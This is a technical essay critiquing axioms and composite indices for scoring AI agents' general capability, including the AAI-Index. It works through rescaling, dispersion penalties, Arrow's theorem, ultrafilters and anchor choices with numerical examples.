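The first term is a weighted average over families. The utility function ψ_t converts the score q(t) on task t into a value, given the threshold Q*(t), and w_k is the weight of family F_k. The second term is the dispersion penalty, which is λ times the variance between the family means q̄(F_k). The third term is γ times the expected cost. The evaluator chooses λ, γ and the weights w_k.

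Let utility equal the score, give both families a weight of one half, and ignore cost. A has family means of 0.85 and 0.40. Each is 0.225 from their average of 0.625, so the variance is 0.225², or about 0.0506, and A's score is 0.625 − 0.0506λ. B's family means are both 0.600, so its score is 0.600 for any λ. B scores higher than A when λ exceeds 0.025/0.0506, or about 0.49.

The choice of γ has a similar effect. If γ is 0.01 per dollar and λ is 0, A loses its lead when running the battery once costs $2.50 more with A than with B. The axioms do not determine γ or λ, so two evaluators who accept the axioms can still publish opposite rankings.

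Chojecki gives a proof that the formula is an AAI functional. The proof assumes that the utility is non-decreasing, concave and steepest near the threshold, and that symmetries only permute tasks within families and change resource units in ways that preserve the cost. The argument for restricted monotonicity is sound, because expected utility cannot fall when the new results dominate the old ones, and the axiom itself assumes that dispersion and cost have not risen. The arguments for the other three axioms have gaps.

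### Naturality and rescaled scores

The proof of naturality omits the rescaling of scores, although rescalings produce an equivalent battery. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* again lists them among the symmetries, but the formula is not invariant under rescaling. When λ and γ are 0, it gives A and B their mean scores, and taking the square roots of the planning scores reverses the order of those means. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki requires all four axioms but also allows an agent's plain expected score to serve as its capability score, which has the same defect.

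One fix is to count only whether each run passed, since rescaling does not change that. But then a score of 0.56 on a task with a threshold of 0.55 counts as much as a perfect score.

Another option is to convert the utility function whenever the scores are rescaled, so that each new score keeps the value of the old score it replaces. If a square root turns 0.81 into 0.9, the new utility gives 0.9 the value that 0.81 had before. The dispersion penalty must then use these values too. This keeps all the information about quality, but somebody has to designate one version of the battery as the original, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. The converted utility may also stop being concave. For example, under the square root, a utility equal to the original score becomes the square of the new score, which gets steeper as the score rises.

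The evaluator could instead forbid rescaling, as Chojecki does for resources when the absolute amount used matters. This is the best choice when the scale has its own meaning. For forecasts, Chojecki requires a proper scoring rule, such as one minus the squared error. Applying the allowed rescaling 1 − √(1 − s) to a score s turns this rule into one minus the absolute error, which is not proper. Batteries that use these two rules would count as equivalent although they reward different answers. But when the scale is arbitrary, forbidding rescaling only makes one grader's choice of scale permanent.

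### A utility that is steepest near the threshold

Chojecki's conditions require the utility to be a straight line from a score of 0 up to the threshold, and it can only flatten above that. Concavity means that the slope below the threshold is at least as great as the slope at the threshold. The slope at the threshold must also be the greatest anywhere, so the two slopes are equal.

If the utility has a slope of 1 up to a threshold of 0.55 and 0.2 above it, raising A's score on t4 from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.10 to that task's utility, but A still fails the task. Raising its score on t3 from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.06, though this turns a failure into a pass. Threshold calibration was supposed to make the second gain larger than the first.

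An S-shaped curve would work better, such as the logistic curve of item response theory centred on the threshold. It is steepest at the threshold and nearly flat far from it. But below the threshold, the curve gets steeper as the score rises, so it isn't concave, and the proof of monotonicity no longer holds. Suppose one agent always scores 0.45 on a task and another scores 0.25 on half its runs and 0.65 on the rest. Their averages are equal, so the steady agent dominates the erratic one. With the curve 1/(1 + exp(−20(q − 0.55))), the steady agent's expected utility is 0.12 and the erratic agent's is 0.44.

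The conflict comes from the axioms as well as the choice of curve. If both axioms apply to raw scores, no formula can satisfy them. Restricted monotonicity requires the steady agent to score at least as high as the erratic one, while threshold calibration requires the erratic agent to score higher, because it passes half the time and the steady one never does. Chojecki's own conditions settle the conflict against threshold calibration. With the utility that flattens above 0.55, the steady agent gets 0.45 and the erratic one 0.41.

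Combining restricted monotonicity with full naturality on raw scores has an even stranger result, which is that agents are ranked by their worst runs. Suppose one agent scores 0.31 on every run of every task, and another scores 0.99 on 99 runs out of 100 and 0.30 on the remaining one. An allowed rescaling can move 0.30 to 0.01, 0.31 to 0.98 and 0.99 to 0.985. The second agent's average is then about 0.975, below the first agent's 0.98, so the first agent dominates. By restricted monotonicity, the first agent must score at least as high as the second on the rescaled battery, and by naturality it must also do so on the original.

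An evaluator can avoid both problems by weakening monotonicity so that it applies only when, for every possible score, the new results are at least as likely as the old ones to reach it. Rescaling doesn't affect that comparison, and every non-decreasing utility is consistent with it, including S-shaped ones. However, the weaker axiom no longer favours reliability, so an evaluator who wants to reward reliability would have to measure it separately, for example by reporting the share of tasks that an agent passes on all ten of ten runs.

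### When the dispersion penalty punishes improvement

To prove threshold calibration, Chojecki argues that a small improvement on one task has a negligible effect on the dispersion penalty. This is incorrect, because the penalty changes at a rate comparable to the gain itself. With K families of equal weight and utility equal to the score, raising the mean m_j of one family changes the total at the rate

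(1/K) × (1 − 2λ(m_j − m̄))

where m̄ is the average of the family means. The rate is negative whenever λ(m_j − m̄) exceeds one half. A's planning mean is 0.225 above its average, so at any λ above 2.22, a small improvement in planning lowers A's score.

| λ | A (planning mean 0.85) | A improved (planning mean 0.90) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.5875 | 0.600 |
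| 3 | 0.473 | 0.4625 | 0.600 |

In the original example, A already passes both planning tasks on every run, so the improvement to 0.90 does not change a pass rate. But the same arithmetic applies to an agent that scores 0 or 1 on each run and passes 85 per cent of its planning runs and 40 per cent of its tool-use runs. At λ = 3, raising its planning pass rate to 90 per cent lowers its score from 0.473 to 0.4625, which contradicts threshold calibration. With the tool-use rate unchanged, a developer could maximise the agent's score, at 0.483, by reducing its planning pass rate to about 73 per cent.

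Restricted monotonicity doesn't cover improvements that increase dispersion, so it allows them to lower the overall score. Setting λ no higher than one half prevents this for any number of families, since no family mean can be a full point above the average. But it also makes the penalty weak. With two families and λ at one half, an agent that scores 1 on planning and 0 on tool use gets 0.375 overall, more than an agent that scores 0.35 on both. The limit on λ must be lower if the utility flattens above the threshold, because the gain from a better score shrinks there while the penalty does not.

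Replacing the variance with extra weight on the weakest family allows a stronger penalty. The score could be (1 − θ) times the average of the family means plus θ times the lowest one, with θ between 0 and 1. An improvement in any family then always raises the score, however large the penalty. B overtakes A once θ exceeds 0.11. The drawback is that, with only five tasks in a family, the lowest mean may be low partly by chance, and this becomes more likely as the number of families grows.

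### Equal weights for families

The formula lets the evaluator give each family its own weight, but the generality axiom requires the score to stay the same when family means are swapped. The proof checks a different property, that tasks within a family are interchangeable. With a weight of 0.7 on planning and 0.3 on tool use, A's results of 0.85 on planning and 0.40 on tool use give a score of 0.715 before any penalty. An agent with those two results swapped scores 0.535. The two scores are equal only when the weights are equal and utility has the same form in every family.

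Unequal weights also make the dispersion penalty more likely to lower an agent's score when the agent improves, because the variance counts every family equally whatever its weight. If planning has a weight of 0.1, a small improvement in A's planning lowers A's score once λ exceeds 0.44. The safe limit of one half for λ therefore depends on equal weights.

Equal weights solve this, but the score then depends on how the evaluator divides tasks into families. If fetching records and filling in web forms become separate families, A's three family means are 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30, and their average is 0.55. A was ahead of B before the split and is now behind, even without a penalty. This split violates the minimum of five tasks per family, but splitting a family can also reverse the ranking in a larger battery. Equal weights also prevent an evaluator from giving more weight to the work a customer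 needs most.

The alternative is to weaken the axiom to allow unequal weights, but require the evaluator to publish them with the reasons. The penalty should then use a variance with the same weights. This suits a score for a particular job better than a score for general intelligence, because the concept of general intelligence doesn't determine how much weight planning should have relative to tool use.

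### A formula that meets all four axioms

Some of these repairs fit together. Let p_k be the average pass rate in family k, and let prices change along with resource units. The formula

Φ = (1/K) Σ_k p_k − λ Var_k(p_k) − γ E[Cost(r)], with 0 < λ ≤ ½

satisfies all four axioms if monotonicity and dispersion refer to passes. Rescaling the scores changes no pass rate. Higher pass rates, with no rise in dispersion or cost, cannot lower the score. Raising one pass rate at the same cost always raises it, because λ is small enough. Families enter symmetrically, and the variance penalizes uneven results.

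Sensitivity is also highest near the threshold. Suppose a task has a threshold of 0.55 and an agent's scores vary normally around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising that average from 0.50 to 0.60 increases the pass rate by 38 percentage points, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.40 increases the pass rate by only 6 points.

Without this random variation, A has pass rates of 1 and 0 and scores 0.375 at λ = ½, while B scores 1. If the evaluator raises every threshold to 0.65, A still scores 0.375 and B scores 0. The formula removes the arbitrary scale of the scores but makes the result depend heavily on the thresholds, which need justification from outside the battery, such as evidence about the quality at which customers accept the work.

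### The geometric mean of normalised results

Computer engineers faced a related problem decades earlier, when they compared computers by running the same programs on each and dividing the times by those of a reference computer. Suppose computer X runs two programs in 2 and 8 seconds, and computer Y takes 4 seconds for each. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y looks 25 per cent slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25 per cent slower. The geometric mean (the square root of the product, for two numbers) is 1 in both cases.

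Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, concluded that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistakes that the geometric mean avoids. They proved that for positive numbers, the geometric mean is the only average with three properties. If all the results are equal, the average equals them. The order of the results does not matter. Finally, multiplying two lists of results together, item by item, multiplies their averages. For an average f of two numbers, the proof takes one line:

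f(x, y)² = f(x, y) × f(y, x) = f(xy, xy) = xy

The steps use order, multiplication and equal results in turn, so f(x, y) must be √(xy). The same argument works for longer lists.

The result is relevant to naturality because changing the unit or reference for one program multiplies every computer's result on that program by the same number. This multiplies every geometric mean by a common factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the values change, and Chojecki requires them to stay the same too. He also allows multiplication by a constant only for resources, not for scores, because a perfect score of 1 would no longer be 1.

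An allowed rescaling of the scores can change which agent has the higher geometric mean. On the original four tasks, B leads A by 0.600 to 0.573. Squaring the scores on both planning tasks is an allowed rescaling, and it puts A ahead by 0.528 to 0.465. The order changes because squaring a task's scores doubles that task's weight in the geometric mean.

The theorem also doesn't prove that customers should care about the geometric mean. Someone who runs each program once waits 10 seconds on X and 8 seconds on Y, even though the two computers tie on the geometric mean. An average of actual times, weighted by how often the user runs each program, is more useful to them. Fleming and Wallace's result applies when the evaluator has only ratios or doesn't want the choice of reference to matter.

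### Arrow's theorem and multi-task benchmarks

A natural response to arbitrary scales is to discard the scores and keep only each task's ranking of the agents. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies voting procedures to benchmarks in this way, partly because averaging treats all the task metrics as the same kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, from cardinal ones, which combine scores. They show that Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result about elections, applies to ordinal benchmarks, with tasks as voters and models as candidates.

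The theorem says that no ordinal benchmark can meet all of the following conditions:

- Non-dictatorship: no single task always decides the order of every pair of models.
- Pareto efficiency: if every task ranks one model above another, so does the benchmark.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- Universality: the benchmark has at least three tasks and works for every list of three or more models and every possible combination of rankings.

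Most ordinal benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. They fail independence. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. A fourth model then enters, below model 2 on every task, without changing the order of the other three on any task. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for model 1, but their rankings give 16.)

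Pareto efficiency is similar to restricted monotonicity but weaker, and non-dictatorship is similar to generality but weaker. Full naturality favours ordinal scores, because rescaling preserves only the order of the runs on each task and which of them passed. Arrow's theorem still doesn't apply to the formula based on pass rates, because passes carry information that a ranking lacks. The agents ranked first and second on a task may both pass or both fail. The formula also scores each agent separately, so adding another agent cannot change the order of A and B unless the evaluator sets thresholds from the results of the agents under test.

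Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured how easily irrelevant changes disturb the rankings those averages produce. They imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. In the four-task battery, halving the gaps on both planning tasks would put B ahead of A. For each of seven cardinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of noise that changed the ranking most, then compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which is how differently its tasks rank models.

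More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and sensitivity. SuperGLUE, whose language tasks resemble one another, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst noise reversed the order of 12 per cent of the pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and noise could reverse 54 per cent of the pairs. On eleven ordinal benchmarks, where the irrelevant change was adding weaker models, the correlation was 0.61.

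These figures describe the worst case the search could find, with up to about 99 per cent of a task's answers replaced, and few evaluators would allow so much noise by accident. But even when at least half of each task's answers stayed intact, 13 per cent of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order. There is also a mathematical reason for the direction of the effect. If one model beats another on every task, no increasing rescaling can reverse the order of their averages. Reversals are possible only when tasks rank the models differently, which happens more in a battery that covers many abilities. A test of general ability needs that variety, so violating naturality is more serious for such a test.

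### When rankings can be combined

Arrow's theorem applies to benchmarks that must handle every possible combination of rankings, some of which real tests may never produce. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in the rankings that make a simple majority rule safe to use. It treats metrics such as accuracy, running time and answer length as voters, so one model ranks above another if it does better on more metrics.

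This rule can produce cycles. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, combining the three metrics this way ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. A search found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Using average ranks avoids cycles but violates independence. For example, on a history test, adding Llama 2 reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

The majority rule works if the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks one model first and ranks the models on either side lower the further they are from it. On questions about human ageing, accuracy ranked a newer version of GPT-4 first, an older version second and GPT-3.5 third, while running time gave the reverse order. Answer length ranked the older GPT-4 first and GPT-3.5 second. All three rankings are single-peaked along the line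 from the newer GPT-4 through the older one to GPT-3.5, and the majority rule ranks the older GPT-4 first.

If the number of metrics is odd and at least three, and their rankings are single-peaked, majority rule gives a complete order without cycles and meets Arrow's other conditions. The same holds if every group of three or more models splits into two parts that all the metrics rank in separate blocks. It also holds for any number of metrics, odd or even, if no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

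Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5 per cent of them, at least one of the three conditions held on all 57 subjects. The majority rule gave a coherent order in 93.65 per cent of the individual cases, against 66.64 per cent for random rankings. When they combined one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency, the share fell to 80.84 per cent. These results may be optimistic for a large leaderboard, because 60 of the 83 groups had only three to five models, and larger groups met the conditions less often. Of the 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, only four met a sufficient condition, though 40 still produced a coherent order.

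The work is mainly relevant to how Chojecki's axioms treat cost. His monotonicity axiom avoids weighing quality against cost, because it applies only when expected cost does not rise. The tractable instance uses γ to set the trade-off between them. Deciding by a majority of metrics requires no such exchange rate, but it counts saving a tenth of a second as much as saving an hour.

Monotonicity also affects how developers can manipulate a ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. It assumes that training on a task makes the model best at that task without changing its other results or its rivals' results. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed training on 22 tasks when ranked by win rate, 13 by arithmetic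 mean, and 12 by median score or pairwise majority. Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is computationally hard (NP-hard) under win rate, but this is a worst-case result, and the problem may still be easy for a particular leaderboard.

The dispersion penalty is meant to discourage this kind of narrow training, but with a safe λ it does so only mildly. If B's developer trains it to a perfect score on both planning tasks and changes nothing else, B's family means become 1.0 and 0.6. At λ = ½, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.78, only slightly less than the 0.80 it would reach without the penalty. Win rate resists narrow training better, but adding new models can then change the order of old ones.

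### Comparing agents with ultrafilters

Arrow's theorem also assumes a finite number of voters. In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann characterized the rules that become possible with infinitely many. Samuel Alexander used their result in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* to compare agents across an infinite list of environments of the kind that Legg and Hutter considered. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. It is a collection of sets that meets four conditions:

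- It does not contain the empty set.
- If it contains a set, it contains every larger set that includes it.
- If it contains two sets, it contains their overlap.
- For every set, it contains either that set or its complement.

One agent is more intelligent than another if the set of environments where it earns more reward belongs to the ultrafilter. For any two agents, exactly one of three results holds: the first is more intelligent, the second is, or they are equal. The comparison is also transitive. If agent 1 earns more than agent 2 on one set in the ultrafilter, and agent 2 earns more than agent 3 on another, then the overlap of the two sets is also in the ultrafilter. Agent 1 earns more than agent 3 in every environment in that overlap, so it is more intelligent than agent 3.

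Some ultrafilters consist of all the sets that contain one particular environment, which makes that environment a dictator. The others, called free ultrafilters, have no dictator. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but cannot write one down explicitly, so nobody can use this method to score a real agent.

The comparison satisfies a strong version of naturality because it ignores the size of an agent's lead. A lead of 10,000 units of reward counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment. The comparison also satisfies monotonicity, because an agent that earns more in every environment always wins. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later used the comparison to prove that some changes of representation preserve relative intelligence,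 but could not prove the same for Legg and Hutter's measure.

Ignoring the size of a lead also makes team results consistent with individual ones. Under an ultrafilter, a team that chooses between two agents by the first observation it receives always beats a team of their weaker rivals that chooses the same way. Averages do not guarantee this. Suppose agent 1 scores 0.5 on planning and 0.9 on tool use, and its rival scores 0.6 and 0.1. Agent 2 scores 0.9 and 0.5, and its rival scores 0.1 and 0.6. Both agents have a higher average than their rivals (0.70 against 0.35). But a team that uses agent 1 for planning and agent 2 for tool use scores 0.5 on both, and the rivals, combined the same way, score 0.6 on both.

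The comparison fails the generality axiom badly. Either the set of planning environments or its complement belongs to the ultrafilter, and performance in whichever set is left out has no effect on the result. In a related theorem, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* considers a team that acts as one of its two members in each environment, and delays the choice until the two would act differently. However well it chooses, the team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members, so a planner combined with an expert tool user scores no higher than the better of the two.

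An ultrafilter cannot avoid dictatorship in a finite battery. With tasks t1 to t4, either the planning pair {t1, t2} or the tool-use pair {t3, t4} must be a winning set. Suppose it is {t1, t2}. Then either {t1} or its complement {t2, t3, t4} is also a winning set. If the complement is, so is its overlap with {t1, t2}, which is {t2}. The same argument applies to {t3, t4}, so one task always decides every comparison. A is the more intelligent agent if that task is t1 or t2, and B is if it is t3 or t4.

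## The AAI-Index and whether it satisfies the axioms

Chojecki published the AAI-Index before he set out the four axioms. The index combines ten axes into a score from 0 to 1. He later claimed that it is a special case of a score that satisfies the axioms. If he were right, an evaluator could defend the index by defending the four axioms, without arguing for each part of the index separately.

### The ten axes

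Each axis starts from a raw value.

| Axis | What the evaluator counts | How the raw value is formed | Default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Uninterrupted actions on each task | Divided by a cap, with a maximum of 1 | 1 |
| Generality | Families whose average quality reaches a threshold | Share of all families | 1 |
| Planning | Plan depth on solved tasks | Divided by a target depth | 1 |
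| Memory/Persistence | Performance after a delay, and retrieval of stored items | Retention half-life combined with recall | 1 |
| Tool Economy | Kinds of tool used, success under drift, tools discovered | Geometric mean of the three, with discoveries on a logarithmic scale | 1 |
| Self-Revision | Gains from changes the agent makes to itself | Divided by a target total gain, with a maximum of 1 | 1.5 |
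| Sociality/Coordination | Improvement when several agents work together | Share of the possible improvement, reduced for deadlock and useless messages | 1 |
| Embodiment (robots) | Success, safety, and agreement between simulation and reality | Geometric mean of the three | 0.5 |
| World-Model Fidelity | Squared error of the agent's stated probabilities | 1 minus the ratio to a reference predictor's error | 1 |
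| Economic Throughput | Tasks per hour at the target quality, and cost per hour | The first divided by the second | 1 |

The evaluator then scales each raw value with two anchors, a lower value L that becomes 0 and an upper value U that becomes 1. In the linear version, a raw value x becomes

(x − L) / (U − L)

and anything outside the range counts as 0 or 1.

Economic Throughput reduces to tasks per dollar because the hours cancel, so an agent that completes ten tasks an hour at $5 an hour scores the same as one that completes one task an hour at 50 cents an hour. In Embodiment, one minor incident per 100 hours is enough to reduce the safety score to 0 under the default penalties, which also reduces the score for the whole axis to 0. Yet Chojecki requires a robot at AAI-2, the third level of his scale, to score at least 0.60 on Embodiment while allowing it one minor incident per 100 hours.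 A robot at that limit could not reach the required score, though he describes the robotics figures as illustrative.

### Self-Revision worked through

Self-Revision has the largest weight. In Chojecki's example, an agent adds a new indexer to its search system, and the share of correct items among those it retrieves on held-out questions rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, so the evaluator also tests a frozen copy of the system, which rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period. The gain credited to the revision is the difference between the two differences:

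(0.84 − 0.78) − (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.04

The evaluator multiplies this by an autonomy factor, which depends on how much of the proposing, building and checking the agent did itself. If people gave only minimal approval, the factor is 0.9 and the revision earns 0.036. The raw score adds up all revisions in the reporting period and divides by a target, Z:

R = (1/Z) Σ (autonomy factor × max(gain, 0))

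With Z at 0.10, this one revision gives a raw score of 0.36. The evaluator must also switch off the new indexer and confirm that the gain disappears.

The formula ignores losses, so chance gains accumulate. Suppose an agent makes revisions with no real effect, and the measured gain is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The average credited gain is then 0.008, and with an autonomy factor of 0.9, about 14 such revisions would earn a full score. Chojecki's plan for OWA-Bench requires significance tests before an agent adopts a revision, which would remove most of these revisions. Subtracting losses would be a simpler protection.

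### From ten axes to one number

The AAI-Index is the weighted geometric mean of the axis scores:

C = (Π x^w_x)^(1/W)

Here x is the score on an axis, w_x is its weight and W is the sum of the weights, which is 10 by default. For software agents, Chojecki removes Embodiment and raises the weights of Planning, Memory and Tool Economy to 1.25 each.

The Human Development Index, a composite index for countries, is also a geometric mean, combining three indices for health, education and income (United Nations Development Programme, *HDR25 Technical Notes*, 2025). In *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019) list reasons for preferring a geometric mean to an arithmetic one. It penalises uneven results, each further gain on the same component adds less, and it is more robust when a component is multiplied by a constant.

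The weights apply to percentage changes in the scores, so the effect of a 0.01-point gain depends on the agent's current score. A 1 per cent rise in Self-Revision has about the same effect on the index as a 1.5 per cent rise in Planning. For an agent with 0.4 on Self-Revision and 0.8 on Planning, a small gain on Self-Revision raises the index three times as much as an equal gain on Planning.

A zero on any weighted axis makes the whole index zero, which Chojecki presents as a strength because an agent can't compensate for a missing ability. But his one table of results, from a simulation of four imaginary kinds of system, doesn't follow this rule. The office-automation bot and the language-model agent both score 0.00 on Self-Revision, so their index should be 0, yet the table gives 0.13 and 0.40. For the most advanced system, the table gives 0.59, but applying the formula to its published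 axis scores with the default weights gives 0.54, and even the arithmetic mean is only 0.57. The table therefore can't serve as a check on the formula, though it does illustrate how a report might be laid out.

### How an anchor reverses a ranking

If we treat the two families in the four-task battery as equally weighted axes with anchors of 0 and 1, agent A scores 0.85 for planning and 0.40 for tool use, and agent B scores 0.60 for both. A's geometric mean is √(0.85 × 0.40) = 0.583, and B's is 0.600.

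If the evaluator raises the lower anchor for planning from 0 to 0.3, A's planning score becomes 0.55/0.7 = 0.786 and B's becomes 0.3/0.7 = 0.429.

| Lower anchor for planning | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.561 | 0.507 |

A now leads, although neither agent has changed. The two tie when the lower anchor is 0.1, and A leads at any higher value up to 0.6, where B's index reaches zero.

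The robustness that Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge describe doesn't help here, because it concerns multiplication. Raising an upper anchor while the lower one stays at 0 divides every agent's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same unless some scores reach the maximum. Raising a lower anchor subtracts the same amount from every score, which is a larger share of a lower score. Before the division, B loses half of its 0.60 and A loses about a third of its 0.85.

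Chojecki suggests a well-tuned language-model agent as the lower anchor and a team of experts or the task's ceiling as the upper one. He wants evaluators to publish both anchors and keep them fixed for a leaderboard period. This prevents anyone from moving an anchor to help a favoured agent, but when the next period begins with a better baseline agent, every lower anchor may rise and the ranking of the old agents may change. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests well-educated adults for the upper anchor. If experts reach 0.9 on a task, well-educated adults reach 0.6 and the lower anchor is 0, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.67 with the expert anchor and 1 with the educated-adult anchor.

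Measurement theorists call a comparison meaningless if a permitted change of scale can reverse it. By that standard, "B has a higher AAI-Index than A" is meaningless unless something outside the data determines the anchors. The Human Development Index has the same problem in principle, but UNDP gives at least one reason from outside the data for its scaling. It takes the logarithm of income before scaling because each additional dollar probably adds less to what people can do. An evaluator of agents could similarly set the lower anchor at the lowest quality of work that customers accept.

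### Levels from AAI-0 to AAI-4

Chojecki also assigns each agent to a level. The agent must pass every requirement, or gate, for that level.

| Level | Main gates |
|---|---|
| AAI-0, fixed automation | Autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted work, almost no planning, no self-revision; fails after minor drift |
| AAI-1, language-model agent | Autonomy of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks, Planning of at least 0.3, three or more tools with 60 per cent success under mild change, no self-revision |
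| AAI-2, self-improving AI | Improvement for at least seven days in one domain, self-revision above zero, maintenance closure |
| AAI-3, "baby AGI" | Improvement at a set rate in several domains, Planning of at least 0.7, Sociality of at least 0.5, a project remembered for 30 days, expansion closure |
| AAI-4, full AGI | Professional human standard in every family, Planning of at least 0.9, Sociality of at least 0.7, sustained improvement, costs competitive with expert teams, both closures |

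Chojecki measures improvement by κ, the rise in the AAI-Index per unit of resources the agent spends. An agent has maintenance closure if it keeps at least 80 per cent of its original index through seven days of drift without human repairs. It has expansion closure if it finds and installs a new kind of tool, and the resulting gain disappears when the evaluator disables that tool. Chojecki also sets default minimums for each axis from AAI-2 upwards, and AAI-3 requires a separate score for human-like cognitive abilities.

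The gates and the index can rank agents differently. With Embodiment left out, an agent that just meets the AAI-4 minimum on every axis has an index of 0.79. An agent with 0.65 on Sociality and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.96 but fails the AAI-4 gate. Every agent at AAI-0 or AAI-1 has an index of exactly 0, because those levels require Self-Revision to be zero. The index therefore can't distinguish between language-model agents that don't revise themselves, however different their abilities.

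Chojecki also presents a theorem that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 agent reaches AAI-4 and then AAI-5, his level for superintelligence, using finite resources. One condition is that the rate of improvement keeps rising towards its maximum however many resources the agent uses. This is impossible because the index cannot exceed 1. For example, an agent at 0.6 that gains at least 0.01 per unit of resources would reach 1 within 40 units and could not improve further. Limiting the condition to a bounded period would remove the contradiction. But the theorem also assumes that every axis below its required level keeps rising at some minimum rate, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

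### Can the index be calculated from the agent representation?

In the moduli paper, Chojecki writes the index as

Φ = exp((1/W) Σ w_x E[log π_x])

where π_x is a rule that calculates axis x from the agent representation and E is the average over the agent's runs. The proof that Φ satisfies the axioms takes two sentences. It asserts that each logarithm rises with performance on its axis, that averaging treats the axes symmetrically and that exponentiation preserves order, and notes that Φ equals the geometric mean when the agent's results don't vary.

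The proof requires the rules π_x to exist. An evaluator can calculate Generality from the scores, and World-Model Fidelity too if the score on each forecasting task is one minus the squared error. Economic Throughput needs only passes and costs. But the representation omits action counts, plan depths, the robot's safety incidents and the list of tools the agent discovered. Sociality requires test runs with different numbers of agents working at once. Self-Revision requires results from before and after each change, plus those of the frozen copy. These two axes compare several representations, so adding columns to the record of one agent's runs would not be enough. The input would have to be a file of evaluations, and the axioms would need restating for such files.

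The average in the formula causes another difficulty, because the score depends on whether the average is taken before or after the logarithm. Suppose an agent gets 0.9 on an axis in half its runs and 0.1 in the rest. The AAI-Index averages the results first and uses 0.5. Averaging the logarithms instead gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and if even one run in a thousand gave 0, the result would be 0. Chojecki's definition of π_x avoids this difficulty because π_x takes the whole distribution and returns a single number, which leaves nothing to average. But his later proof about small changes in results applies π_x to each run separately. An evaluator should keep the original definition and find a new proof for the later result.

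### Improvements that lower the index

Each logarithm rises with performance on its axis, as claimed. But restricted monotonicity concerns performance on tasks, and performing better on tasks can lower the score on an axis.

Sociality measures how much of the possible improvement over a single agent a team of agents achieves. If a single agent averages 0.6 and the best team averages 0.8, the team achieves half of the possible gain of 0.4, so the raw score is 0.5 before penalties. If the developer improves the single agent until it also averages 0.8, the raw score is 0. With every other axis at 0.8, this improvement lowers the AAI-Index from 0.76 to 0, even if it is the same in every family and uses no extra resources. A perfect agent must score 0 on both Sociality and Self-Revision, because neither a team nor a revision could improve its results.

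This violates restricted monotonicity. Measuring the team's final quality instead of its lead over one agent would fix Sociality. Self-Revision already acts partly as a gate and could become a fully separate one, because a record of past improvement fits poorly in a score for present ability.

An optional adjustment for uneven agents has a similar fault. It multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest axis score to the median. With three equally weighted axes at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the adjusted index is 0.283. Raising the middle score to 0.55 makes the axes slightly less dispersed, but the adjusted index falls to 0.279 because the median has risen.

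### Weights, thresholds and changes of scale

The default weights break the symmetry that the proof relies on. Suppose an agent scores 0.4 on Self-Revision, 0.9 on Embodiment and 1 on the other eight axes. Its index is 0.87, but swapping the first two scores raises it to 0.94. Equal weights would remove this asymmetry, but the generality axiom concerns families of tasks, and several axes may draw on the same family. The index would satisfy the axiom directly only if each axis corresponded to one family.

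The index fails threshold calibration for a different reason. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so the index is most sensitive to an agent's lowest axis, whether or not the agent is near a threshold on that axis.

The index also isn't natural if evaluators may rescale scores. For example, an agent that scores 0.9 and 0.2 on a family of two tasks, each with a threshold of 0.55, averages 0.55, so the family counts towards Generality. If the evaluator takes square roots of the scores and the threshold, the average becomes 0.698 and the threshold 0.742, so the family no longer counts. Chojecki describes the index as invariant under such changes if the scaling step absorbs them. This is true of any score, since an evaluator can always convert the new numbers back before using them. Here, the evaluator would have to convert them before averaging.

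### The index or its logarithm?

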